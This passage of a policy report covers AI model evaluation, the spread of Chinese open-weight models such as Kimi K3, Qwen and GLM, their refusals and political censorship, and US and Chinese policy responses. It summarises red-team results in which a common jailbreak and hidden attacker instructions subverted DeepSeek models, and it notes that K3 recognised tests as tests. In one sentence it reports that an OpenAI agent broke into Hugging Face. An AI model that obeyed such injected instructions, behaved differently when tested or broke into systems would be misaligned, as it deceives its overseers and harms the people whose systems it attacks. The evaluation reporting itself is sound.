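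In both programs the company chose its assessors, and METR works with both. The assessors seem to be serious critics, but a company that disliked a report could decline to renew, which gives assessors that want to stay a reason to be tactful. In September, before it signed with OpenAI, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the visits may achieve little if assessors get too little access or money, or if companies ignore their findings.

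### Open weights and uninvited testers

Anyone can test an open-weight model without an invitation from its developer. The three institutes in the first joint exercise could each run Llama, and when their scores differed, they could recheck the same model to find the cause. French testers ran a model on their own machines to try a different way of grading. Testers can also train the safeguards out of an open-weight model, as a criminal could, to see what it would do without them. The developer has no right to remove anything from the testers' report.

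Testing can be difficult even when a model's weights are open. The largest models need expensive hardware, and according to the network's guide, hosting companies can run the same model in ways that change its abilities. Testers can also learn little from the weights about how the developer trained the model or used it internally, which the assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI are there to examine.

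Still, a developer that releases a model's weights loses control over who evaluates it. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and most of the strongest closed ones are American. CAISI can therefore test a Chinese open-weight model and publish the results without permission, as it has done, but a Chinese institute has no equivalent way to test an unreleased model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

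### Testers without leading models

A country doesn't need both leading models and its own testers to influence how the world tests AI. Singapore produces none of the world's leading models, but it led most of the joint exercises, supplied the software that ran them, and wrote the instructions that graders in other countries followed. Britain has no chatbot developer to match the leading American ones, but it coordinates the network and publishes Inspect. Kenya, with far fewer resources, wrote ten of the fraud tasks and graded the answers in Kiswahili.

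Having both strong models and capable testers does not guarantee influence either. China has both, and its testers include the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But it is not a member of the network, and the guide shows no trace of Chinese work, although many people download Chinese models. The United States has both and is a member, and its draft became the guide's main source even though it had taken part in only one of the three joint exercises. Writing a usable text early seems to have mattered more than running the tests.

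These countries have influenced how people test models, but the companies with the best closed models decide what outsiders may see and mostly set their own limits on acceptable risk. A Chinese laboratory could adopt the testing methods without joining any organization, because the guide, Inspect and Moonshot are all free to download. Researchers in London and Singapore could then compare its results with their own.

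## Kimi K3 and Qwen, and what spreads with a free model

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, just before the Shanghai conference where WAICO's founding members signed on, and posted the model's weights on Hugging Face eleven days later. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, or parameters, and the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted it as the largest free model in the world. In August, Chatham House reported that K3 ranked third on the Vals Index, compiled by the testing company Vals AI, behind two versions of Claude.

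*Kimi K3*, the model card Moonshot AI released with the weights, gives results on 45 benchmarks. K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on most of them, usually by a few points, and beats both on some. Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, though. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro that spring and found it about eight months behind the American frontier, while the benchmarks DeepSeek had picked made it look two months behind.

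### Why a company gives away its best model

AI models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, but a computer running it has to hold all of them in memory. At about four bits each, they take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, while a good laptop has 32 gigabytes of memory. Most people therefore use K3 on servers belonging to Moonshot or another host. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, about half the price of some American competitors, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. Within 48 hours of the launch, Moonshot had too few computers to meet demand and stopped taking new subscribers.

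K3's license requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, as Sharma notes. A hospital can run the model on its own machines, but a cloud company big enough to undercut Moonshot needs that agreement first. Moonshot's revenue from paid access reportedly tripled after the release.

In an interview that Cheung and Wang quote, Li Zixuan, a product director at the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu), gave two reasons for publishing weights. The first is that a company becomes famous for the free model and then earns money from paid access. The second is that Americans are reluctant to send data to a Chinese company's servers, so a closed Chinese model would not get into the American market at all. Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud business. Publishing the weights also lets Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to a popular model. But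 ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has kept Qwen 3 Max closed too.

The Chinese state has its own reasons to support these releases. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, says that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing help Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. It also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe the approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" to create lasting dependence. That is lock-in, but Li's reasons would be enough to explain the releases without a lock-in motive.

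### Downloads, derivatives and paying customers

Downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones in 2025, according to Cheung and Wang. Chatham House, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that Qwen models have been downloaded nearly one billion times. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, more than any other family.

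Hugging Face counts a download whenever a computer requests certain files from a model's page, usually a small configuration file. If a company's automated software tests fetch a Qwen model fifty times a day, they add more than 18,000 downloads a year, even if nobody at the company uses the model for anything else. Counts of derivative models are as hard to interpret, because uploaders name the original model themselves, and a compressed copy or a student's abandoned experiment counts as much as a commercial product.

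These counts can also miss real use. A bank that downloads Qwen once and serves a million customers with it adds one download, or none if it gets the file from Alibaba's own site. American use is wide, but the House Homeland Security Committee calls it "hard to track" because companies can rename a model and build it into other products. In March 2026 critics attacked Cursor, an American coding tool, for building its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5.

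A strong model does not always spread quickly. In December 2025, CAISI rated Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released. A month after its release, it had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

Paid traffic would better measure who depends on a model, but no figure seems to cover the whole market. The best-known partial figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. In a December 2025 study, OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open-weight models handled about 13 percent of the service's tokens over a year, and nearly 30 percent in some weeks. Those figures overstate the models' share of spending, because OpenRouter's customers like to switch models, some of the use was free, and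 large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Revenue is still small compared with the number of downloads. Z.ai took in $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), though its revenue has doubled every year since 2022.

### What is in the file

In a June 2026 article with Xu Lei, Zhang Huibin argues that rules are more persuasive when they arrive with a useful technology than when they are exported on their own. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, similarly warns that wide use of Chinese systems embeds Communist Party ideology in foreign ones "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

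Both arguments depend on the model file containing something that affects what its users later accept. A developer first trains a model on an enormous amount of text to give it knowledge, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some of them. Both stages change the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets the results of both.

A host can add filters that check questions and answers, but these stay on the host's servers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1. In DeepSeek's own app, filters interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive political topics. Someone who downloads R1 doesn't get these filters, but the model's training still makes it avoid some of the same topics.

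### Refusals

CAISI has published five evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025:

| Published | Model | Safeguards and security | Chinese political content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1 and V3.1 | Much weaker than American models | Four times as many misleading official narratives as American models |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Not reported | High in Chinese, low in English |
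| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not reported | Not reported |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | Mixed | Not reported |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Did not stop attempts at hacking | Not reported |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. The American models answered 8 percent. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey hidden instructions from an attacker, such as an order to send phishing emails.

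GLM-5.2, released nine months later, did much better. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. China's rules for chatbots don't list hacking as a specific risk, so Z.ai probably didn't train these refusals to pass a Chinese assessment. They look more like what any developer selling to businesses abroad would want.

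GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI asked it to turn known software flaws into working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks either.

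Anzen Research, a little-known auditor that tested K3, warns that some of the refusal figures it reported measure the hosting company's filters as well as the model. K3 also recognized nearly every test as a test, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

Removing the safety training from downloaded weights costs a tiny fraction of what the model cost to make. CAISI therefore calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. A company that downloads the model to answer customers' emails has no reason to remove its refusals and will probably keep the ones Z.ai chose. Criminals do have a reason, so the refusals mostly affect people who wouldn't have asked for help with an attack anyway.

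### Political topics

Political restrictions are the most distinctively Chinese feature of these model files. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions, its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. A Mexican or Egyptian user would therefore see few of these talking points unless they asked in Chinese.

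Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more precise test on ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community. They gave each model the same political request, changing only whether it concerned China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. They also refused requests to help organize people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese censors, who target collective action more than criticism.

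Suppose a student in Nairobi asks one of these models to draft a call for a march. According to these results, the model is less likely to refuse if the march is in Nairobi than if it is in Chengdu. The restriction protects the Chinese government, and a Kenyan government that wanted the same protection would have to train its own restrictions into the model. A country can therefore use these models without accepting China's rules for AI.

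Liu and colleagues could not tell how much of the pattern comes from Chinese regulation and how much from the developers' other choices. They also could not fully separate the effects of the weights from those of the hosts' filters, although the open-weight models showed the same pattern.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides stronger evidence that the weights carry this training. It compared two versions of Qwen2.5, one from before and one from after its developer taught it to follow instructions. The researchers adjusted the earlier version until its internal activity matched the later one's on ordinary topics. The match held everywhere except on political topics sensitive in China. The same procedure on Meta's Llama 2 produced no such gap.

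### What survives in a derivative

A developer can build on a model by training its weights further or by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The evidence is mixed on whether political restrictions survive. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Naseh and colleagues in which R1's restrictions carried over to models distilled from it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports the opposite result from CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco.

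CTGT trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and tested both models on 152 pairs of questions, each with one about China and a similar one that wasn't. DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. The model trained on its answers said the evidence showed that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

CTGT tested one pair of models and did not establish why the restrictions disappeared. A distilled model usually starts from another model and keeps much of what that model learned. Some of the distilled versions of R1 that DeepSeek released started from Qwen, so Naseh and colleagues' result could partly reflect Qwen's own political training. The questions a developer uses for distillation probably matter too, since a model that learns only DeepSeek's answers about bond prices has few chances to learn its evasions about Tiananmen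 Square.

Further training can reverse the restrictions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes groups that retrained R1 on factual answers to questions it used to avoid, and others that edited its weights. Both methods produced models that answered the questions and were about as good at reasoning as before. But people will only do this if they think it's worth the effort, and a company that uses R1 to sort invoices won't bother, because that work doesn't involve restricted topics such as Tiananmen Square.

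Câmara (2026) argues in *Inherited Weights* that a derivative keeps its base model's most important features, including its knowledge and opinions. Câmara runs a company that develops competing models, but a good deal of research supports parts of the argument. Further training changes a model's style with little data, but the model learns new facts slowly, and learning them makes it invent more answers. Refusals, which developers add late in training, would therefore be easier to replace than knowledge.

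### Vocabularies and formats

The vocabulary of tokens is harder to change than the refusals, because anyone who replaces it must retrain the part of the model that reads text. Câmara measured how many tokens the Universal Declaration of Human Rights takes in each language, relative to English:

| Language | Qwen 2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | OpenAI's 2024 vocabulary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.13 |
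| Portuguese | 1.45 | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.42 |
| Yoruba | 4.24 | 4.49 | 3.14 |
| Hindi | 5.15 | 2.97 | 1.53 |

A company that sells Hindi text generated by a Qwen 2.5 derivative needs about five times as many tokens as it would for English. That raises its costs and leaves less room for long documents. The cause is the model's vocabulary, which Qwen's Chinese developers chose and which remains in products that others build on the model. This vocabulary has nothing to do with safety, and it gives Indian developers a reason to start from another model.

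Formats mostly spread the other way, from American companies to Moonshot. K3's paid service accepts requests written for OpenAI's or Anthropic's services, so customers can switch to K3 or away from it with few changes. K3's weights come in a number format that an industry group dominated by American chip companies published in 2023, and Dell's catalog offers K3 for servers with Nvidia chips. Moonshot is behaving like the firms with small networks that Katz and Shapiro describe, which want compatibility with large networks.

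DeepSeek has tried to lead. Sharma reports that in August 2025 it released a model in an unusual data format, which it said was for the next generation of Chinese chips. When its latest model came out in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers could run it on the first day. But moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes days, and Sharma does not consider any model a standard yet. If one became a standard, buyers would have a reason to choose Chinese chips but no reason to use a Chinese safety threshold.

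### Published safety tests

A developer can also set an example by publishing its safety tests, but Chinese releases offer few such examples. Z.ai reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyberattacks, hijacking or safeguards, according to CAISI. None of the 45 benchmarks on K3's model card tests whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

The card mentions refusals in a note on Moonshot's own coding test, which includes some security tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused or fell back on 14 of 80 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity guard caught 10. The note gives no figure for K3. Safeguards lower the American models' scores in a comparison like this.

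Z.ai changed its practice in August with GLM-5.3. It had trained the model to find and exploit security flaws, and announced it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published hacking scores, worked with vetted security partners and then released the weights under a license with almost no conditions, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes.

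American companies were already testing models with selected partners before release. Z.ai adopted part of this practice without any law or standards body requiring it, although competitors and governments were watching. The Chinese rules described earlier don't require such a delay. If other developers copy it, they will do so because they saw Z.ai do it, since the weights contain no record of how the model was released.

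### American values and an American examiner

American models carry values too. As Câmara points out, the opinions a model expresses tend to reflect the people who wrote most of its training text, and American developers decide what their models refuse. A closed American model spreads its developer's rules abroad more effectively than a free model does, because the rules are harder to escape. If Claude declines a security task, an engineer in São Paulo can't retrain it, and Anthropic can change the rules for every customer in a day.

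Much of the evidence on Chinese models comes from CAISI, a part of the US Commerce Department whose tasks include assessing "adversary" AI. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Politics may also affect when results are published. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the department's leaders hesitated.

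CAISI's method favors American models in the tests of safeguards, because CAISI tested them with the filters their public customers get but ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai might add. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might give different results. The comparison is still fair to someone deciding whether to download the weights, because they won't get Z.ai's filters either.

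The results don't read like propaganda, though. CAISI reported that K2 Thinking was fairly uncensored in English and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. In September 2025 it found that an American model cost less than DeepSeek's best at similar performance, but by May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. Britain's institute also put its name to the K3 results. Others can repeat the public tests on the same weights, but not the safeguard tests, because CAISI keeps those questions private.

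### Washington's response

Before K3, the US government had already acted against Chinese AI in its own systems. The defense bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models within 30 days. In June 2026 a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell them. The Trump administration held off on adding them to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

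K3 revived the argument. A week after its launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand and of secretly distilling Claude Fable. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026, The Next Web). If Kratsios is right about the distillation, some of what spreads with K3 came from an American company.

The administration considered putting Moonshot on the Entity List and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Many of them use open models or sell the computing power to run them.

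Opponents also argued that a ban would fail. A commentary reposted in ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) argues that developers elsewhere would keep using the models and American researchers would fall behind. It adds that when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Chinese experts quoted in Zhang Yiyi's *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, attributed the proposed ban to American fear of losing a monopoly.

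By mid-October the government had neither listed Moonshot nor banned Chinese models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Congress was considering narrower measures. One bill would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would cover developers besides DeepSeek, as well as derivatives, including models distilled from Chinese ones. To enforce that, the Pentagon would need to know where a renamed model came from.

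The government did act on the inputs to Chinese models. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September three agencies accused Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others of extracting billions of tokens from American models. Since November 19, a Commerce Department rule has required licenses for advanced chips in overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, instead of its usual six months, if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

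In its joint report, published on November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee compared the models to Huawei equipment and said that replacing them can take months. Its recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models American organizations run, and punishing illicit extraction. In early December Congress was still negotiating the defense bill.

Slowing Moonshot's releases may do more to limit its influence than a trade listing would. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 while on the Entity List. A listing can cut a company off from American suppliers, but it doesn't stop people from downloading the company's models.

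Some American companies are competing with free models. Nvidia has released Nemotron 3.5. Reflection AI, a start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released the 501-billion-parameter Beam in October. The House Homeland Security Committee nevertheless found that the United States had no open-weight model competitive at the price and performance businesses want. Nvidia gains whether or not the American models succeed, because people who download any free model need chips to run it.

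### Norms that depend on access

OpenAI and Anthropic let only registered organizations use their most capable hacking models. This norm works as long as nobody gives away a model of similar ability. UK AISI found that the best open-weight model of June 2026 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

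K3 still trailed the strongest American models in the British and American tests. It completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while they averaged 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, it never gained full control of a target, while they did so in about 20. But the House Homeland Security Committee cites a September finding by an American developer that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

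Five months gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tools, so restricting access is still useful. That time ends when another developer, in any country, publishes a comparable model, so one developer cannot extend it by being stricter with its own customers. The EU's code of practice already exempts a model from its rules on theft if a more capable free one exists.

Rules that apply to services are more durable. A hospital or a bank has to follow its regulator's rules whether its model came from Hangzhou or San Francisco. K3's size also helps regulators for now, because running it requires a data center, and governments can impose duties on hosting companies. But GLM-5.3 is about a ninth of K3's size, so it would be much easier for criminals to run in private.

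Free Chinese models have done little so far to spread a Chinese safety norm. Their political training concerns China and fades in other languages, and their refusals resemble those of American models and can be removed. They do more to weaken any norm that relies on keeping capable models out of the wrong hands. American open-weight models have the same effect when they are capable enough. Beijing may have noticed the problem too, since it is considering limits on the release of its best weights. Z.ai's two-week delay gave its partners a head start on GLM-5.3, but then anyone could download a model with the kind of skills for which OpenAI and Anthropic require registration.

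## Governments that build on Chinese models

A ministry that downloads Qwen or GLM-5.3 can keep the file forever, and no company can switch it off. That appeals to governments that want "sovereign AI", meaning AI that no foreign supplier can cut off or control. But running a model also takes chips, software and trained people, and a government can depend on foreigners for any of them.

### Malaysia's one-day announcement

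On May 19, 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched an AI system that ran a DeepSeek model on eight Huawei Ascend chips, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*. Eight chips fill about one server, but Teo's prepared remarks promised 3,000 Huawei units by 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Downplays Huawei Deal as US Checks China's AI Reach* (2025).

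A week earlier the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could violate American export controls, though it later softened the wording. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, responded to the launch by writing that "the full Chinese stack is here". On May 20 Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei without giving a reason.

The next day the trade ministry denied that the government had developed, endorsed or coordinated the project, and promised "full compliance with all applicable export control laws" (The Star, *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies*, 2025). The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, called Malaysia "fiercely independent" (Domino Theory, *Malaysia’s Retraction of Support for Huawei-Powered Sovereign AI Project Reveals an Upside*).

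The Malaysian government seems to have controlled very little of this "sovereign" system. Skyvast, a private Malaysian company, ran the cloud and had signed a memorandum with Huawei the month before. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* reports that $60 million of the project's money was meant for chips. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none. The trade ministry said a project of this importance would need legal and operational checks, but neither it nor Teo is reported to have mentioned a safety test.

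American pressure over the chips worked because Malaysia stood to lose large data centers that American companies were building there, and those companies needed Washington's goodwill to fill them with Nvidia chips. The same pressure could not have removed DeepSeek's model from the computers of Malaysians who had already downloaded it.

### Singapore changes its base model

AI Singapore, a state-funded program, makes SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia. It built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025) presents this as a move away from Meta. Developers trained the model further on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. According to China Daily (2025), Alibaba supplied the base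 model and technical help with the later training, while AI Singapore prepared the regional data and ran the evaluations.

By May 2026 AI Singapore had moved to a newer Qwen model. According to its model card, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* was trained partly by distillation from a much larger Qwen model. AI Singapore released it under a license that allows almost any use. The model is about 34 gigabytes and runs on a single high-end Nvidia chip, so a hospital in Jakarta could run it without contacting Alibaba.

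AI Singapore tested the model mostly with its own test set, SEA-HELM, which covers translation, reading and knowledge of local culture. It used an American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to grade conversations. The only test close to safety measures whether the model can recognize abusive text, not whether it will write it. AI Singapore warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and that nobody tested it against attempts to get around its restrictions. It says users should do their own safety training.

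Singapore's safety institute, which is separate from AI Singapore, led most of the evaluation network's joint tests, so the country has the skill to test models for safety. AI Singapore has left safety to whoever builds a product on its model. A bank that did no further safety work would be relying on whatever refusals the model kept from Qwen, and AI Singapore doesn't vouch for those.

Alibaba did adopt one Singaporean test, SEA-HELM, at least for its advertising. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba’s Qwen Powers AI Singapore’s latest LLM* (2025) promotes the November model as the leader on that test, much as Chinese facial recognition companies advertised their rankings in the American government's test.

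### Tanzania and Cameroon

Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads Tanzania's ICT Commission, is developing a sovereign AI model that local start-ups can build on with either Chinese or American models. The state would control the shared part and let each start-up choose its supplier. By analogy with telecom, Tanzania should be an easy customer for Chinese AI, because Chinese firms built its national fiber network with Chinese state loans. But Mwasaga told Capelouto (2026), in *Token diplomacy*, that "America leads the pack" and China is "just catching up".

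Cameroon was one of the eight biggest recipients of Huawei projects in Carter and Carter's data. Its government is testing a small model for civil servants that was trained on the government's own data and runs on an IBM mainframe. The government therefore controls the data but depends on an American company for the machine.

Capelouto mentions no safety tests in either country. A pilot and a project still in development are thin evidence, and both governments could buy from China later. But having a Chinese telecom network does not seem to have determined their choice of supplier, since a mainframe can come from a different company than the phone masts.

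Many officials at the Geneva summit were wary of Chinese models, according to Capelouto, because the developers don't disclose their training data and the models can repeat Beijing's positions on sensitive subjects. For example, an agency that used a DeepSeek-based assistant to study chip policy might get Beijing's view of Taiwan's chip industry.

### The layers around a model

Some layers around a model are harder to replace than others. Chips are hard to replace mostly because of software. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips with a set of tools called CUDA, and a team that has spent years tuning its code for them has to rework much of it to use Huawei's. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that Chinese products were quickly eroding Nvidia's software advantage, according to Cheung and Wang. But production is limited, and it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

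DeepSeek's number format was meant to help Chinese chips run AI models. A model's weights are fractions that a computer has to round. Eight bits allow only 256 values, so a group of weights shares a scaling factor that stretches those values to the right range. In DeepSeek's format, the factor is always a power of two, so a chip can apply it by adding to an exponent instead of doing a full multiplication. Thirty-two eight-bit weights and their shared eight-bit factor take up 33 bytes, compared with 128 bytes for the same weights at the usual 32 bits each.

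The format comes from the same American-led specification as Kimi K3's format, and Nvidia's newer chips support it, though Sharma presents it as obscure. It makes DeepSeek's models easier to run on Chinese chips without making them harder to run on Nvidia's.

Eight Chinese chipmakers had chips that could run DeepSeek's latest model on the day it was released. They probably received the model in advance, so the coordination looks deliberate. Buyers of Chinese chips can therefore expect new Chinese models to work immediately, but the wait on American chips is only a few days, which is little reason to change suppliers.

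Cloud services are harder to leave because a ministry that rents Huawei's or Amazon's servers also puts its databases, logins and backups there. Huawei opened a group of data centers in Egypt together with an Arabic language model, and Z.ai offers "sovereign AI agents" to governments in the Belt and Road program. These sales most resemble ZTE's in Ethiopia, because one supplier provides most of the system. But Sharma notes that African sovereign AI projects rely heavily on American clouds and grants, so many are already tied to the United States for cloud services.

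Engineers prefer the tools they know. Huawei has promised to train 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, and American companies run similar programs. Some of those engineers will later advise ministries on what to buy. But much of what they learn, such as how to clean data or check a model's answers, would be useful with any supplier's models.

Sharma thinks the need for the next release is what ties a government most strongly to its model supplier. But as long as several suppliers give away comparable models, the government can get that release from a different one.

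### When switching pays

A government should change suppliers when the yearly gain from switching, multiplied by the years it will use the new model, exceeds the cost of migration. Suppose a finance ministry runs a tax chatbot on a Chinese model and could move to an American one, which it would use for three years. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | First year: one service, 5 trained staff | Fifth year: ten services, 50 trained staff |
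| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapting software, at $20,000 per service | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Further training on the ministry's data, at $60,000 per service | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Retesting, at $40,000 per service | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| Retraining staff, at $4,000 per person | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of migration | $140,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Gain over three years | $360,000 ($120,000 a year) | $900,000 ($300,000 a year) |

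The ministry should switch in the first year but stay in the fifth, when it would need almost five years of use to recover the cost. The cost of switching has grown tenfold by then and the gain only two and a half times, because most of the savings come from the tax chatbot and the nine newer services have few users. If the gain had also grown tenfold, the ministry would be as free to leave as it was at the start, so lock-in requires the cost of leaving to grow faster than the benefit.

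This calculation counts all the further training as a cost of changing supplier, but the ministry would have to do much of it even if it kept the same one. It will want a newer model, and the results of training one Qwen model don't carry over to the next. AI Singapore moved from one Qwen model to another in six months and had to train and evaluate again.

If the ministry switches suppliers when it would have upgraded, it pays the $1 million for training and testing either way. Switching then costs an extra $400,000, for software and staff, which is less than the $900,000 gain. The ministry can reuse its training examples with any model if it has kept them. If a contractor did the training and owns the data, the ministry has to start over, whatever country the contractor comes from.

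A ministry can switch models cheaply at almost every new release, but a phone company can switch suppliers cheaply only when its equipment wears out, every several years. The American program to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment approved costs of about $40 million per project. At that cost, a carrier that switched for commercial reasons and kept the new equipment for ten years would need to gain $4 million a year to break even.

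### Washington cuts off two models

Governments that rent American models run a different risk, which is that they can suddenly lose access. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter that required a license before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company couldn't separate foreigners from other users on short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

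Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and worried about its hacking abilities. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had turned up only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

The legal basis was new. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the department had told companies for years that using software remotely was not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. One customer with employees in Canada sued.

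On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners from the order on Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The order had lasted eighteen days.

Capelouto writes that the order caused massive disruption for companies and governments outside the United States. It also hurt American sales efforts. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, cites a Politico report that the order had "unnerved" executives whom the administration was encouraging to sell American AI abroad.

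The order would not have affected a ministry in Jakarta that ran a Qwen model on its own servers. This gave Chinese officials a ready argument for open weights when they arrived at the Geneva summit a week after the order ended.

### Beijing considers its own limits

China may also restrict its models. In May 2026, at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers:

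1. Developers of basic, general-purpose open technology would only file with a regulator.
2. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
3. Developers would in principle not release core technology that affects national security, or would release it only within strict limits.

In July Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. According to Nusca's *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (2026), the talks covered open and closed models, including unreleased ones. Officials also discussed making leaks or theft of the technology a national security offense. In *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), Trivium China interprets this as Beijing wanting the control over releases that Washington already had. Ten days after the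 Reuters report, Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that countries should "encourage open source".

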